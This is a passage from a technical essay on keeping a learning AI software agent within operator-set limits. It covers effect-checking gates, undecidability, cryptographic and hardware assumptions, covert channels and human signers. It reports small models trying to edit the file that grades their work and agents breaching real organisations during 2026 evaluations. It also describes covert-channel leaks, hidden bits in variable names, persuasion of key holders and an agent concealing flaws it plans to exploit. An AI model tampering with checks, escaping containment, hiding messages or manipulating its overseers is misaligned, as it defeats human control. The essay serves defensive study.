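- δₕₐₛₕ is the chance that someone substitutes different rules behind the same digest.

A forbidden action can run only if at least one of these events happens, so its probability is at most the sum of their probabilities. Learning changes which actions the agent proposes, but the gate still checks every proposal, so the bound has no term for how good the agent's learned judgment is.

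The bound can still be weak. Suppose the checker has a one in 10,000 chance of underestimating an action, independently each time, and checks 500 actions a day. Over thirty days, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.9999¹⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 78%.

Learning can also matter indirectly. Qin and colleagues say that it affects none of the three terms, which is true if δₐ(*n*) is a limit that holds for every possible series of proposals. If δₐ(*n*) is only an error rate measured on a sample of actions, an agent could learn which actions the checker misjudges and propose more of them. Their system also gives the agent a record of past refusals to help it avoid forbidden actions, and this record could help it find the checker's mistakes.

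Only the operator's signature can raise the ceiling. The signature covers the current digest, the old and new versions of the file, the reason, the time and a one-time number, so nobody can reuse it for a different change. The agent may lower its own ceiling without a signature, but swapping one right for another counts as raising it. An attacker who hijacks the agent could therefore make it give up rights it needs, and the operator would have to sign to restore them, but this is much safer than letting the attacker add rights.

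*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a companion article, applies the same rule to robots that keep learning. A robot could learn new skills within its limits on its own, but moving to a new body or changing model supplier would require a signature. Qin and colleagues warn that this makes the operator's key and attention the root of trust, and that signing becomes a formality if it happens too often. They suggest a lighter procedure for routine changes within limits the operator has already approved. They disclose that they built the research system they use as their main example. They know of no test that has followed one robot through its whole working life under such rules.

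### Reading a secret and then using the network

Two permitted actions can be harmful in combination. Suppose the software agent is allowed to read a customer's confidential crash report and to ask questions on a software library's public forum. The operator doesn't want it to post the report there.

| | Read a secret | Use the network | Send a secret over the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority ceiling | yes | yes | no |
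| Open the crash report | yes | no | no |
| Post a question | no | yes | no |
| Open the report, then post its contents | yes | yes | yes |

Opening the report and posting a question are each within the ceiling. If the gate only combined their entries, it would get "yes, yes, no" for the sequence, which is also within the ceiling. The last column is needed because the two actions together send a secret, which neither does alone. With that column, the gate refuses the sequence. A gate that checks only a list of approved action names cannot record this combined effect.

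Qin and colleagues' second theorem extends this to skills the agent builds for itself. If the operator has labelled the basic actions correctly and the checker counts every effect their combinations can have, every new skill the gate admits will stay within the ceiling, however many the agent builds.

That condition is harder to meet with a language model than with an ordinary program, because the gate would have to detect the crash report's contents in a forum post even if the model had reworded them. The cautious solution is to assume that everything the model writes after opening the report may contain the secret, as with the labels that spread through an agent's memory. The agent then can't use the forum for the rest of the session, even to ask a harmless question. If the model opens the report and posts the question as separate actions, the gate also needs a record of the first to decide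 whether to allow the second.

### What happened behind the gate

Qin and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on software maintenance. Each model had to repair faulty code while the test program repeatedly reported that the code was still failing its check. Mistral proposed a forbidden edit in 27% of runs and Qwen in 31%. In all 12 runs of the task where it did this most often, each model tried to change the file that graded its work. The rate was zero or low on tasks that the model could solve without breaking the rules, so an operator would have found it hard to predict this behavior from easier tasks.

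The gate detected and rejected every forbidden edit. Without it, the edits took effect, though none produced a passing result.

The gate did not prevent useful work in these tests. On one task, Qwen found an honest repair in all 12 runs with the gate and in 9 of 12 without it. On the tasks with the most forbidden proposals, neither model found a repair with or without the gate.

Qin and colleagues then tried 32 attacks on the checker itself, disguising each of four forbidden effects in eight ways. They compared four versions of the checker.

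| What the checker examined | Forbidden attempts it allowed | False-allow rate |
|---|---|---|
| The action's name or stated purpose | 24 of 32 | 0.75 |
| Forbidden words in the request | 16 of 32 | 0.50 |
| The file that the request referred to | 8 of 32 | 0.25 |
| The file that the program opened as it ran | 0 of 32 | 0.00 |

The table is good evidence that checking effects works better than checking names. The zero in the last row is weaker evidence that the best checker is secure. Zero failures in 32 independent trials would still be compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. These trials were not fully independent, since each disguise gave the same result for all four effects. Treating them as eight trials, one for each disguise, raises the limit to about 31%.

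The attempts also did not test the best checker on new problems. According to Qin and colleagues, some of these disguises had defeated the simpler checkers before the team built the last one. A capable attacker would look for a disguise that isn't in the test.

The last checker also tracks only files opened inside the process it watches. The software agent constantly starts other programs, such as compilers and test runners, so its checker would need to work in the kernel, which Qin and colleagues suggest for a later version.

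In a separate test of whether a model could learn the limits for itself, each model wrote a general rule from a record of its refused actions, then used the rule on unfamiliar tasks. The rate of forbidden proposals fell from 34% to zero for Mistral, from 43% to 26% for Qwen, and from 55% to 43% for Phi-3.5-mini, a third small model. But a control with scrambled reasons for the refusals worked as well for Mistral and better for the other two. The models seem to have become more cautious in general without learning the operator's specific rule. With only seven unfamiliar tasks, none of the improvements was statistically significant.

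Two much stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose no forbidden action in a related test, whether or not they had a rule to follow. That is encouraging, but it is no evidence of how well the gate would hold if a model of that strength tried to defeat it. All the attempts to tamper with the grading file came from models with about 7 billion weights.

### Why no checker can judge every program

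The first theorem requires a checker that never underestimates an action. A checker that refuses everything meets this requirement but is useless. The ideal checker, which would refuse every program that could exceed the ceiling and allow all the others, cannot exist for arbitrary programs.

Suppose one did, and it could always tell whether a program would write to the rules file. Take any program *M* and build a second program that does the following:

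1. Run *M* in a simulation that cannot touch any files.
2. If *M* finishes, write to the rules file.

The second program writes to the rules file if and only if *M* finishes. The checker's verdict would therefore show whether *M* ever finishes, the same undecidable question that prevented checking a changing access matrix for leaks.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and takes a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled. Running the program for a million steps reveals no violation, but that doesn't prove the next step is safe.

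The limit applies to much more than writing to one file. Rice's theorem, as stated in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026), covers any property that depends only on what a program computes. If some programs have the property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies the theorem to rules an operator might want, such as "this agent stays within its refund limit".

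A time limit makes the question decidable, since the checker can run the program until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always correct must take nearly that long on some programs. Franco and Gershenson show that with limits on memory and time the problem is still PSPACE-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method and most experts doubt that one exists. They also prove that combining agents that are each safe on their own can produce an unsafe system.

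These results are about the worst case. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty is not typical and comes from programs designed to cause it. This is of limited reassurance when the agent under suspicion writes the programs, because it could design them that way.

The operator can avoid the problem in two ways. One is to block a forbidden action when a program attempts it, as the kernel blocks writes to protected files, instead of predicting the attempt.

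This works for simple prohibitions but less well for secrecy. To decide whether a program has leaked a secret, a checker has to compare what the program published with what it would have published if the secret had been different. Pérez-Acle shows that some leaks can never be confirmed this way, because a program that has stopped publishing looks the same as one that is slow. A gate that protects secrets therefore has to block some harmless messages too.

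The other way is to restrict the actions the agent can request. Qin and colleagues recommend a fixed set of action types whose effects a monitor can follow. The software agent might be able to edit a file in the workspace, run the tests, save a note and request a release. Three of these have simple, known effects, but the effects of running the tests are harder to follow because the tests can contain any program. The core module can handle this by treating the program as if it will use every right it has. If the process can read and write only the workspace and has no network connection, its worst possible effect is within the ceiling, so nobody has to analyse the code.

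Some legitimate work becomes impossible as a result, such as a test that downloads a library. Pérez-Acle describes the general form of this compromise. A gatekeeper needs a list that a machine can check, which includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The list can include or omit any other program, so the gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program correctly.

### Can a definition of security cover the result itself?

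Even a perfect effect checker would miss a flaw hidden in the agent's bug fix, because writing source code is within the ceiling and a sabotaged fix has the same effect on the files as a genuine one. To exclude sabotaged fixes, a definition of security has to cover the quality of the result.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a definition, using the kind of game cryptographers use to define secure encryption. Let φ(prompt, context, result) equal 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise. The context is everything the model reads besides the prompt, such as a web page. An AI system is *p*-complete if, when nobody interferes, φ = 1 with probability at least *p* for prompts and contexts produced by any efficient algorithm.

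In the security game, the attacker chooses the prompt and gets a list of powers. He may be able to see the weights, add training data or choose the context. He wins if φ = 0, and his advantage is

> Adv = Pr[the attacker wins] − (1 − *p*)

The system is ε-secure if no efficient attacker with those powers has an advantage greater than ε. The definition excludes trivial wins, such as training a model to claim that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

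Suppose the software agent fails to produce acceptable work 5% of the time, and an attacker who writes bug reports can raise that to 25%. The attacker's advantage is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. Subtracting the ordinary failure rate separates the effect of the attack from ordinary mistakes, but it also means a poor system can count as secure. An agent that fails half the time, and no more often under attack, gives the attacker no advantage.

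The definition makes it easier to compare claims about different systems, but nobody can measure the advantage exactly because φ is what Villa and colleagues call "not implementable". No program can decide in general whether an answer is correct, useful and harmless. The proof in *Governable AI* has a similar gap because it refers to a set of acceptable commands but gives no way to recognise them.

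Villa and colleagues suggest dividing the standard φ into parts. One AI proposes a result that meets the first part, and another accepts or rejects it under the second. They prove that if each AI is complete and secure for its own part, the combination is complete and secure for the whole. But the second AI may need to be about as complex as the first, in which case people couldn't check it as thoroughly as a small rule module. A company could combine a simple module that reliably enforces narrow rules with a complex filter that attempts to judge everything, as long as the filter cannot overrule the module.

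Villa and colleagues also find that learning conflicts with one strict definition of privacy, under which an attacker who sees the finished model can't tell which of two items was in its training data. If replacing one training picture never makes a noticeable difference, then replacing all of them one by one makes little difference either, so a model that met the definition could not learn to distinguish cats from dogs. They conclude that developers should identify the data that is really confidential and either keep it out of training or check the model's answers for it.

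### Errors in the rules themselves

Because nobody can program φ, operators write rules that approximate it. Villa and colleagues note that Progent, a system that restricts which tools an agent may use, depends on people writing correct and complete policies by hand. In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) measured how often people and language models make mistakes when writing such rules.

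The two researchers used five public access policies, each with a plain-language description and a formal list of permissions. One of them read the descriptions and wrote denial rules for a trusted checking program to enforce. They then checked these rules against every possible request, up to 794,250 for one policy. Sixteen of the 23 rules based on sentences with an explicit restriction, such as "only" or "except", refused at least one request the policy allowed.

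Three language models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, did the same task without seeing the formal permissions. They made this mistake in 63 of 109 rules. The largest model still got half of its rules wrong.

Requests were usually refused wrongly because a local restriction was read as a general one. For example, one description said that only the sales department could view invoices, but a later rule let auditors read them too. Another rule in the policy allowed 97% of the wrongly refused requests. Without further checking, the sets of denial rules would have blocked 16% to 78% of the requests that the policies granted. These figures come from only two policies, because the other three contained no explicit restrictions.

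Refusing too much is safer than allowing too much, but an operator whose agent can't do its work may loosen the rules. Twelve of the 113 rules written by the language models blocked nothing. One of them applied only to "registered" private receivers of documents, but all 16 private receivers in the data were unregistered. Someone reading such a rule would believe that it provided protection.

A complete check finds both kinds of error, and checking the whole first set of rules took about a tenth of a second on a 2014 laptop. Testing a sample is much less reliable. If a rule wrongly refuses 400 of 600,000 possible requests, a random sample of 1,000 has about an even chance of missing the error. The software agent's access matrix has only 4 subjects, 7 partitions and 3 kinds of right, which makes 84 possible requests, so the employees who sign the rules file could read the outcome of every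 one before they sign.

This check compares the denial rules with the permissions in the policy, so it can't identify a permission that the operator should never have granted. Qin and colleagues describe the same problem as a contract that is "frozen wrong". The agent can't do useful work if the authority ceiling is too low, and it can do harm without needing a signature if the ceiling is too high. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati prove that if the denial rules don't cover a dangerous request, the checking program doesn't change the outcome.

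## Which assumptions fail against a highly capable system?

Each guarantee described so far depends on facts that the design can't check. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a system that attaches signed records to an agent's actions, so that a checking program can trace each action back to someone's permission. The paper assumes that no attacker can break the hash function SHA-256, forge an Ed25519 signature, alter the checking program or bypass the operating system's isolation. It calls these "explicit assumptions, not properties proved by the protocol".

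The software agent depends on a similar list.

| Assumption | What depends on it | What an attacker gains if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The mathematics is hard | Every signature, digest and encrypted partition | Valid signatures on rules he wrote himself |
| The programs are correct | The core module, the kernel and the code that verifies signatures | A way past a check while every signature stays valid |
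| The isolation is complete | Secrecy of the keys and the weights | A route for data that no program checks |
| The hardware is sound | Sealed keys and attestation | The keys, or a false statement about which software is loaded |
| Nobody deceives the key holders | Every change to the rules | Genuine signatures on harmful rules |

### Hard mathematics

Nobody has proved that forging a digital signature is hard. Cryptographers have proved only that anyone who could forge ML-DSA signatures efficiently could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. They believe those problems are hard because many people have tried to solve them and failed. Hash functions such as SHA-256 don't have even this conditional kind of proof, so the evidence for their security is that attacks have failed so far.

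A full proof that a signature scheme is secure would also have to prove that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Anyone can check a signature quickly, so forging one would be quick too.

Widely trusted assumptions about how hard a problem is to solve can also turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, stated in 1999, says that the time needed to solve puzzles in which one sets yes-or-no switches to satisfy a list of rules grows exponentially with the number of switches. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the proof-checking program Lean had accepted the argument but that outside experts had not yet reviewed it. According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna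 inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę*, Anthropic announced a nearly identical proof within hours and estimated that more than 800 papers had relied on the hypothesis.

The new method has little practical effect so far and doesn't break any signature scheme in use. But it shows that a long record of failed attacks is weaker evidence of security than it was when only people were attacking.

### What quantum computers threaten

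A large quantum computer could work out a private key from its public key in the two older families of signatures, RSA and elliptic curves (which include Ed25519). No such machine exists yet. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) notes that 15 is the largest number anyone has factored on a quantum computer without cheating. Hash functions and symmetric encryption are much less exposed. The best general quantum method reduces a search of 2²⁵⁶ keys to about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is still out of reach.

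Companies have adopted post-quantum encryption faster than post-quantum signatures because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when a quantum computer becomes available. By October 2025, most human traffic through Cloudflare already used post-quantum encryption. A forged signature is useful only while some machine still accepts the old key, so the operator of the software agent could safely sign the rules file with elliptic-curve keys until shortly before such computers arrive.

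This reasoning doesn't apply to the root of trust, because a key fixed in a processor has to last as long as the processor does. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told owners of national security systems to prioritize firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, which may be impossible to update after purchase (MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*). New equipment for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027 (The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*). Other US agencies have until the end of 2031 to change the signatures on their most important systems (MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends finishing the whole transition by 2035 (Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum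 transition on track*).

### Weaknesses that AI has found in the schemes themselves

A flaw in a cryptographic scheme is worse than a flaw in one program that uses it, because it also affects every program that implements the scheme correctly. In March 2026, *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* stated that language models "cannot attack the mathematical algorithm layer", but this claim was out of date four months later.

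Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a NIST standard. Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, this cut the expected work of recovering a private key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. The attack took 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES*. At the same speed, 2⁶⁴ steps would take about 28,000 years.

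The larger versions of HAWK remained impractical to attack, but they would have needed keys twice as long to regain the intended security. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* (2026).

The HAWK attack took the model about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The human operator, who wasn't an expert in lattices, mostly gave advice about project management. In a second project, the model sped up the best attack on a weakened form of AES by a factor of 200 to 800. That result doesn't threaten encrypted partitions, because the attack covers only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages.

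*CryptanalysisBench* (2026) measures this ability with 191 tasks, mostly based on schemes from four NIST competitions. Models tested on it found a new attack on an encryption scheme called SpoC and an error in the published security proof of another, KINDI. The KINDI result shows that published proofs can contain errors, so trust in a conditional proof also depends on the people who checked it.

None of these schemes protects a real system. ML-DSA might protect the agent's rules file, so a result that Anthropic published on November 30, 2026 is more relevant. Unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm that solves some of the lattice problems behind ML-DSA faster than earlier methods, but only at sizes far larger than anyone uses. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026), this is because the algorithm gains its advantage as the individual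 blocks of the lattice grow, while ML-DSA keeps its blocks at size 256 and adds more of them to increase security. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest version of ML-DSA.

That estimate comes from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of independent cryptographers. The panel also expects somebody to refine the attack soon. Anthropic still considers ML-DSA one of the strongest schemes available, but The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes it as calling the result "a limited signal that weaknesses in structured lattices could be found in the future".

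Within days, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet today. They said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat. US agencies likewise saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The companies did not name the affected schemes, and neither did the agencies, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes.

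On December 3, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve (thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*). Both are also bringing forward their switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Outsiders can't judge a weakness that nobody has described, but these plans suggest that both companies take it seriously. An operator whose rules file still relies on an elliptic-curve signature therefore has a reason to replace it well before a quantum computer exists.

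### Two signatures on one file

The review group recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. The operator could sign version 8 of the rules with both ML-DSA, which is based on lattices, and SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that depends only on hash functions, and have the core module require both signatures. An attacker who broke the lattice scheme would still lack a valid SLH-DSA signature.

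Leslie Lamport's 1979 signature scheme depends only on a hash function, *H*. To sign one bit, the operator first picks two random secrets, *x*₀ and *x*₁, and publishes *H*(*x*₀) and *H*(*x*₁). She then reveals *x*₀ to sign a 0 or *x*₁ to sign a 1. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed secret and comparing the result with the published value. A 256-bit digest requires 256 such pairs, and the signature consists of 256 secrets of 32 bytes each, or 8 KiB.

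A different rules file has a different digest, so a forger would need at least one secret that the signer hasn't revealed. The forger would have to recover that secret from its published hash. Each set of secrets is a key that the signer can use only once, because a second signature would reveal more of the secrets. SLH-DSA joins a huge number of these keys through hash trees.

The drawback of SLH-DSA is its large signatures. The smallest is 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for the smallest ML-DSA signature and 64 for Ed25519. This is a serious problem for a website that sends signatures with every connection, but not for a rules file that changes once a month.

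Two signatures don't help if both schemes use the same hash function and that function fails. The weight digests, the chained log and the hash tree over the core module's partition would fail too. No attack on SHA-256 comes close to this, but a careful operator would choose schemes with different hash functions and leave room in the file format for new ones.

### Correct programs

A bug in the verification code can defeat a secure signature scheme. In April 2022, Neil Madden, a security researcher, disclosed that recent versions of Java accepted an elliptic-curve signature made of two zeros as valid for any message. The scheme's specification requires the verifier to reject zeros, but a rewrite of the code had left out that check. A core module with this flaw would accept any rules file with such a signature, so no one would need to steal a key.

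*Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (2026) collects evidence on whether software for the new post-quantum signatures will have similar problems. It concedes that review and testing may have improved, but notes that new code is appearing faster than ever and is often buggy. Signing with both an old and a new scheme limits the damage here too, because one faulty verifier can't approve a file on its own.

AI models have become very good at finding such mistakes. Anthropic says that its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, found and exploited flaws in almost every piece of software its researchers tried, including several major cryptographic libraries. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model independently. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. It also solved 73%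 of expert-level exercises that require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

Much ordinary software contained such flaws. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for companies that want to find flaws in their own systems, uncovered more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within weeks, according to ITWeb. These figures don't give the chance that a particular 3,000-line core module has a flaw, but the operator should assume that a capable agent may find any flaw in the module or the kernel.

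### The seL4 proof and its exclusions

The strongest answer to this problem is a proof that a program has no mistakes of a certain kind. seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel reduced to the few functions that everything else needs. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein and colleagues (2009) gave a computer-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C behave exactly as a mathematical specification requires. Such a proof would have exposed the Java mistake if the specification had required the check on zeros.

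*seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell et al., 2011) showed what this means for an access matrix. If the kernel starts with permissions that match the operator's policy, no program running on it can change data that the policy doesn't let it change. Programs also can't gain rights beyond the policy, provided that the policy doesn't let them pass rights between partitions. The theorem holds for every program, including one written by a very capable AI.

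The proof has stated limits:

- It assumes that the hardware works as its manual describes.
- It trusts the kernel's start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code.
- It requires the operator to restrict devices that can write to memory without going through the processor.
- It doesn't cover the programs that run on the kernel.

The last of these matters most for the software agent. seL4 could guarantee that the model's process never writes to the core module's memory, but the operator would need a second proof that the core module reads the path `Rules/limits` correctly. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. At the same rate, a proof for a module of 3,000 lines would take about seven person-years, and each change would add more.

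### Covert channels

The integrity theorem doesn't cover what a program can find out or pass on. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) considered a customer who lets someone else's program work on his private data. Access rules can stop the program from keeping a copy, writing to a file or sending a message. But it could also hide information in the customer's bill, or signal by changing how heavily it loads the computer. Lampson called the last kind a covert channel, meaning one not designed to carry information.

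Suppose one of the company's agents can read the key store because of a configuration error, but has no network connection. A second agent on the same machine can send email but not read keys. The first agent runs a heavy calculation for one second to signal a 1 and rests for one second to signal a 0. The second reads each bit by timing its own tests. At one bit per second, it receives a 256-bit key in a little over four minutes. No file is transferred, so no signature or permission is involved.

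Even at 1,000 bits per second, a covert channel would take 35 years to leak 140 GB of weights. An operator who can't close every covert channel can therefore still protect the weights by keeping the channels slow. That isn't enough to protect a short key, which should be kept in a device that never releases it.

Giving each agent a fixed share of the processor, or a separate machine, removes most timing signals, but the agent can still hide information in its ordinary output. If it has two equally good names for each of 100 variables in a program, its choices can carry 100 bits to anyone who later reads the code, and a reviewer would see nothing wrong. Zheng and Yang list covert channels among the things their system doesn't try to prevent, which is the honest choice for any system that publishes text or code.

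### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, two boundaries failed while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability. One should have isolated the test from real systems, and the other should have kept the agents apart. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI contained the agents after linking them to the attack, and later paused part of its training for two weeks.

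On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic then halted its external hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

These incidents are evidence about operators as much as about AI. Both companies employ security specialists and knew the models under test were good at hacking. So someone should test the software agent's network boundary from inside before each deployment, and there should be a second, independent barrier behind it.

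### Sound hardware

A company that rents machines in a data centre has to trust whoever runs the data centre, unless the chips themselves protect its data. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys hardware that offers this protection. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that encrypts a program's memory and isolates it even from the operating system and the machine's owner. As with a TPM, attestation lets the company check which program is inside before sending it keys. NVIDIA's H100 extends this protection to the graphics processor, where the model runs.

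The protection covers only what is inside the boundary. Forough and colleagues point out that an agent's memory service, tools and messages to other agents may be outside it even when the model's computation is inside. Attestation identifies the program but doesn't measure its quality.

Several attacks published in 2025 and 2026 went for the boundary itself.

| Attack | What it required | What it broke |
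|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access and a device costing about $50, placed between the processor and its memory | Protected memory on Intel SGX, and attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 | The key that Intel SGX uses for attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | The same, for newer memory | Attestation keys on Intel's newer chips, and secrets on AMD's |
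| StackWarp (2026) | Administrator control of the host machine, but no physical access | The integrity of programs in protected virtual machines on AMD chips |

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way the chip encrypts memory. To save time, it always encrypts the same data at the same address identically, so someone watching the connection to the memory can recognise repeated values. This is a milder form of the weakness in He and colleagues' encrypted text fields. AMD issued updates against StackWarp, but Intel and AMD consider attacks through physical access to the memory out of scope for these products.

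An attestation key is the worst thing to lose, because an attacker who has it can make an ordinary computer pass as a protected one, and the operator will then send that computer the run key.

The software agent can't attach a device to a memory chip, so the three physical attacks require a human accomplice if the machine is in the company's own locked room. In a rented data centre, the people with physical access work for someone else. An agent that gained administrator control of the host would have the access that StackWarp requires. The operator should therefore treat secure hardware as one layer of defence and also choose who may touch the machine.

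### Key holders who cannot be deceived

If every other assumption holds, an agent that wants different rules can still ask for them. Three of the five employees need only agree.

People can be deceived without any argument. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, cites research in which attackers forged approval requests or showed the user one action while the system carried out another. An employee who reads the draft and computes its hash on her own device has some defence against this. Errico also warns that users may fall into the habit of clicking yes, described earlier, because an agent can take hundreds of actions a minute.

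Persuasion is a harder problem. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results show that AI can change what people think and do, even when it costs them money.

They apply only partly to signing. An employee who signs the rules should have a checklist, a colleague to consult and an earlier version to compare with the draft, none of which is available to a person deciding whether to donate. But the agent works with these employees every day and can learn which arguments each of them accepts. When it asks for wider permissions, it may truthfully describe the hours that the current limits waste.

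Requiring several signatures helps if the employees decide separately. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of persuading any one of them to sign a harmful change. By the same calculation as for stolen keys, it then has about a 0.9% chance of persuading at least three of the five. If one argument persuades all of them or none, the chance stays at 10%. To keep the decisions independent, at least one signer should see only the proposed change and a human colleague's reasons for it, and should never discuss it with the agent.

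### A thousand attempts

Small chances of failure add up when an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.1%:

| Attempts | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 99% |

A human intruder rarely gets a thousand attempts, but an agent running continuously could make that many in an afternoon, and 1,200 agents could exceed that number with one attempt each.

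The table applies to software flaws, isolation gaps and tired reviewers. It doesn't apply to guessing a 256-bit key, because *p* is so small that repeated attempts don't help.

**Detection** changes the result most. Suppose the operator notices a fraction *d* of the failed attempts and shuts the agent down at the first one she notices. The agent's chance of ever succeeding is then

> *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

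With *p* = 0.1% and *d* = 5%, this probability is about 2%, however long the agent keeps trying. Without detection, it would approach 100% as the attempts continued. A monitor that catches only one in 20 failed attempts is therefore still very valuable, provided somebody acts on the alarm. An operator who simply restarts the agent after each alarm gets little of this benefit.

**Limits on attempts** work even if no one notices an attack. If the core module stops the agent after ten refused actions, the agent's chance of success is 1%, and it can't continue until a person has looked at the log.

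**Replacing keys** helps against attacks that progress gradually. If a covert channel leaks one bit of a 256-bit key per hour, the attacker has the whole key within eleven days. If the operator replaces the key every week, the attacker gets 168 bits and still has to guess the other 88, which takes up to 3 × 10²⁶ trials. Replacement also makes a stolen key useless, even if nobody noticed the theft.

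The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones aren't. An attack on a flaw the module doesn't have will fail every time, while an agent that learns from each refusal will improve its chances. The agent may also be able to practise unobserved. If the core module runs on Linux, the agent could study the same public code in its own workspace for weeks, then make a single attempt on the real system. Detection and attempt limits would then apply to one attempt instead of thousands. This is a reason to hide the core module's code from the model's process, and a stronger reason to keep that code small enough that the agent finds no flaws by practising.

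### Can defenders find the flaws first?

The operator can use the same models as the attacker to find weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic argue in their joint statement that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that holding back legitimate research would not stop others from making the same discoveries. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a co-author of the backdoor proofs described earlier, for the second point. The HAWK case supports their argument, because a model found the weakness before any product used the scheme, and the designers withdrew HAWK the day after the attack became public.

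Defenders still have to verify and repair the weaknesses they discover. Mythos found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Anthropic expects human checking to become the bottleneck in cryptography, as it already has for software flaws. An attacker can skip this checking and simply run the attack to see whether it works. Early discovery also doesn't help if a key is fixed in hardware, because the company may only be able to replace it by buying a new machine. A list of unrepaired weaknesses is also a target, which is why the two companies have restricted access to their findings.

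The balance between attack and defense depends on how much code the defender has to protect and how often it changes. An operating system with tens of millions of lines changes constantly, so defenders repair flaws while programmers add new ones. If a core module has only 3,000 lines and changes once a month, the operator can have models attack a copy for weeks, repair the flaws they find, and repeat until they find none. That still wouldn't prove that no flaw remains, for the reason Anderson gave about tiger teams.

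Models could also write the long proofs that made seL4 so expensive to verify. The operator wouldn't have to trust the model that wrote them, because a small program checks each step, as Lean did for the proofs about the Exponential Time Hypothesis. People would still have to read the theorem and decide whether it states the property they want.

The choice of model matters for the attacks on a copy, because an agent that aims to exploit a flaw in its own core module has a reason not to report it. Another copy of the same model may have the same reason or miss the same flaws. The operator should assign the attacks to models from different developers, plant a few known flaws in the copy, and check which ones the models report.
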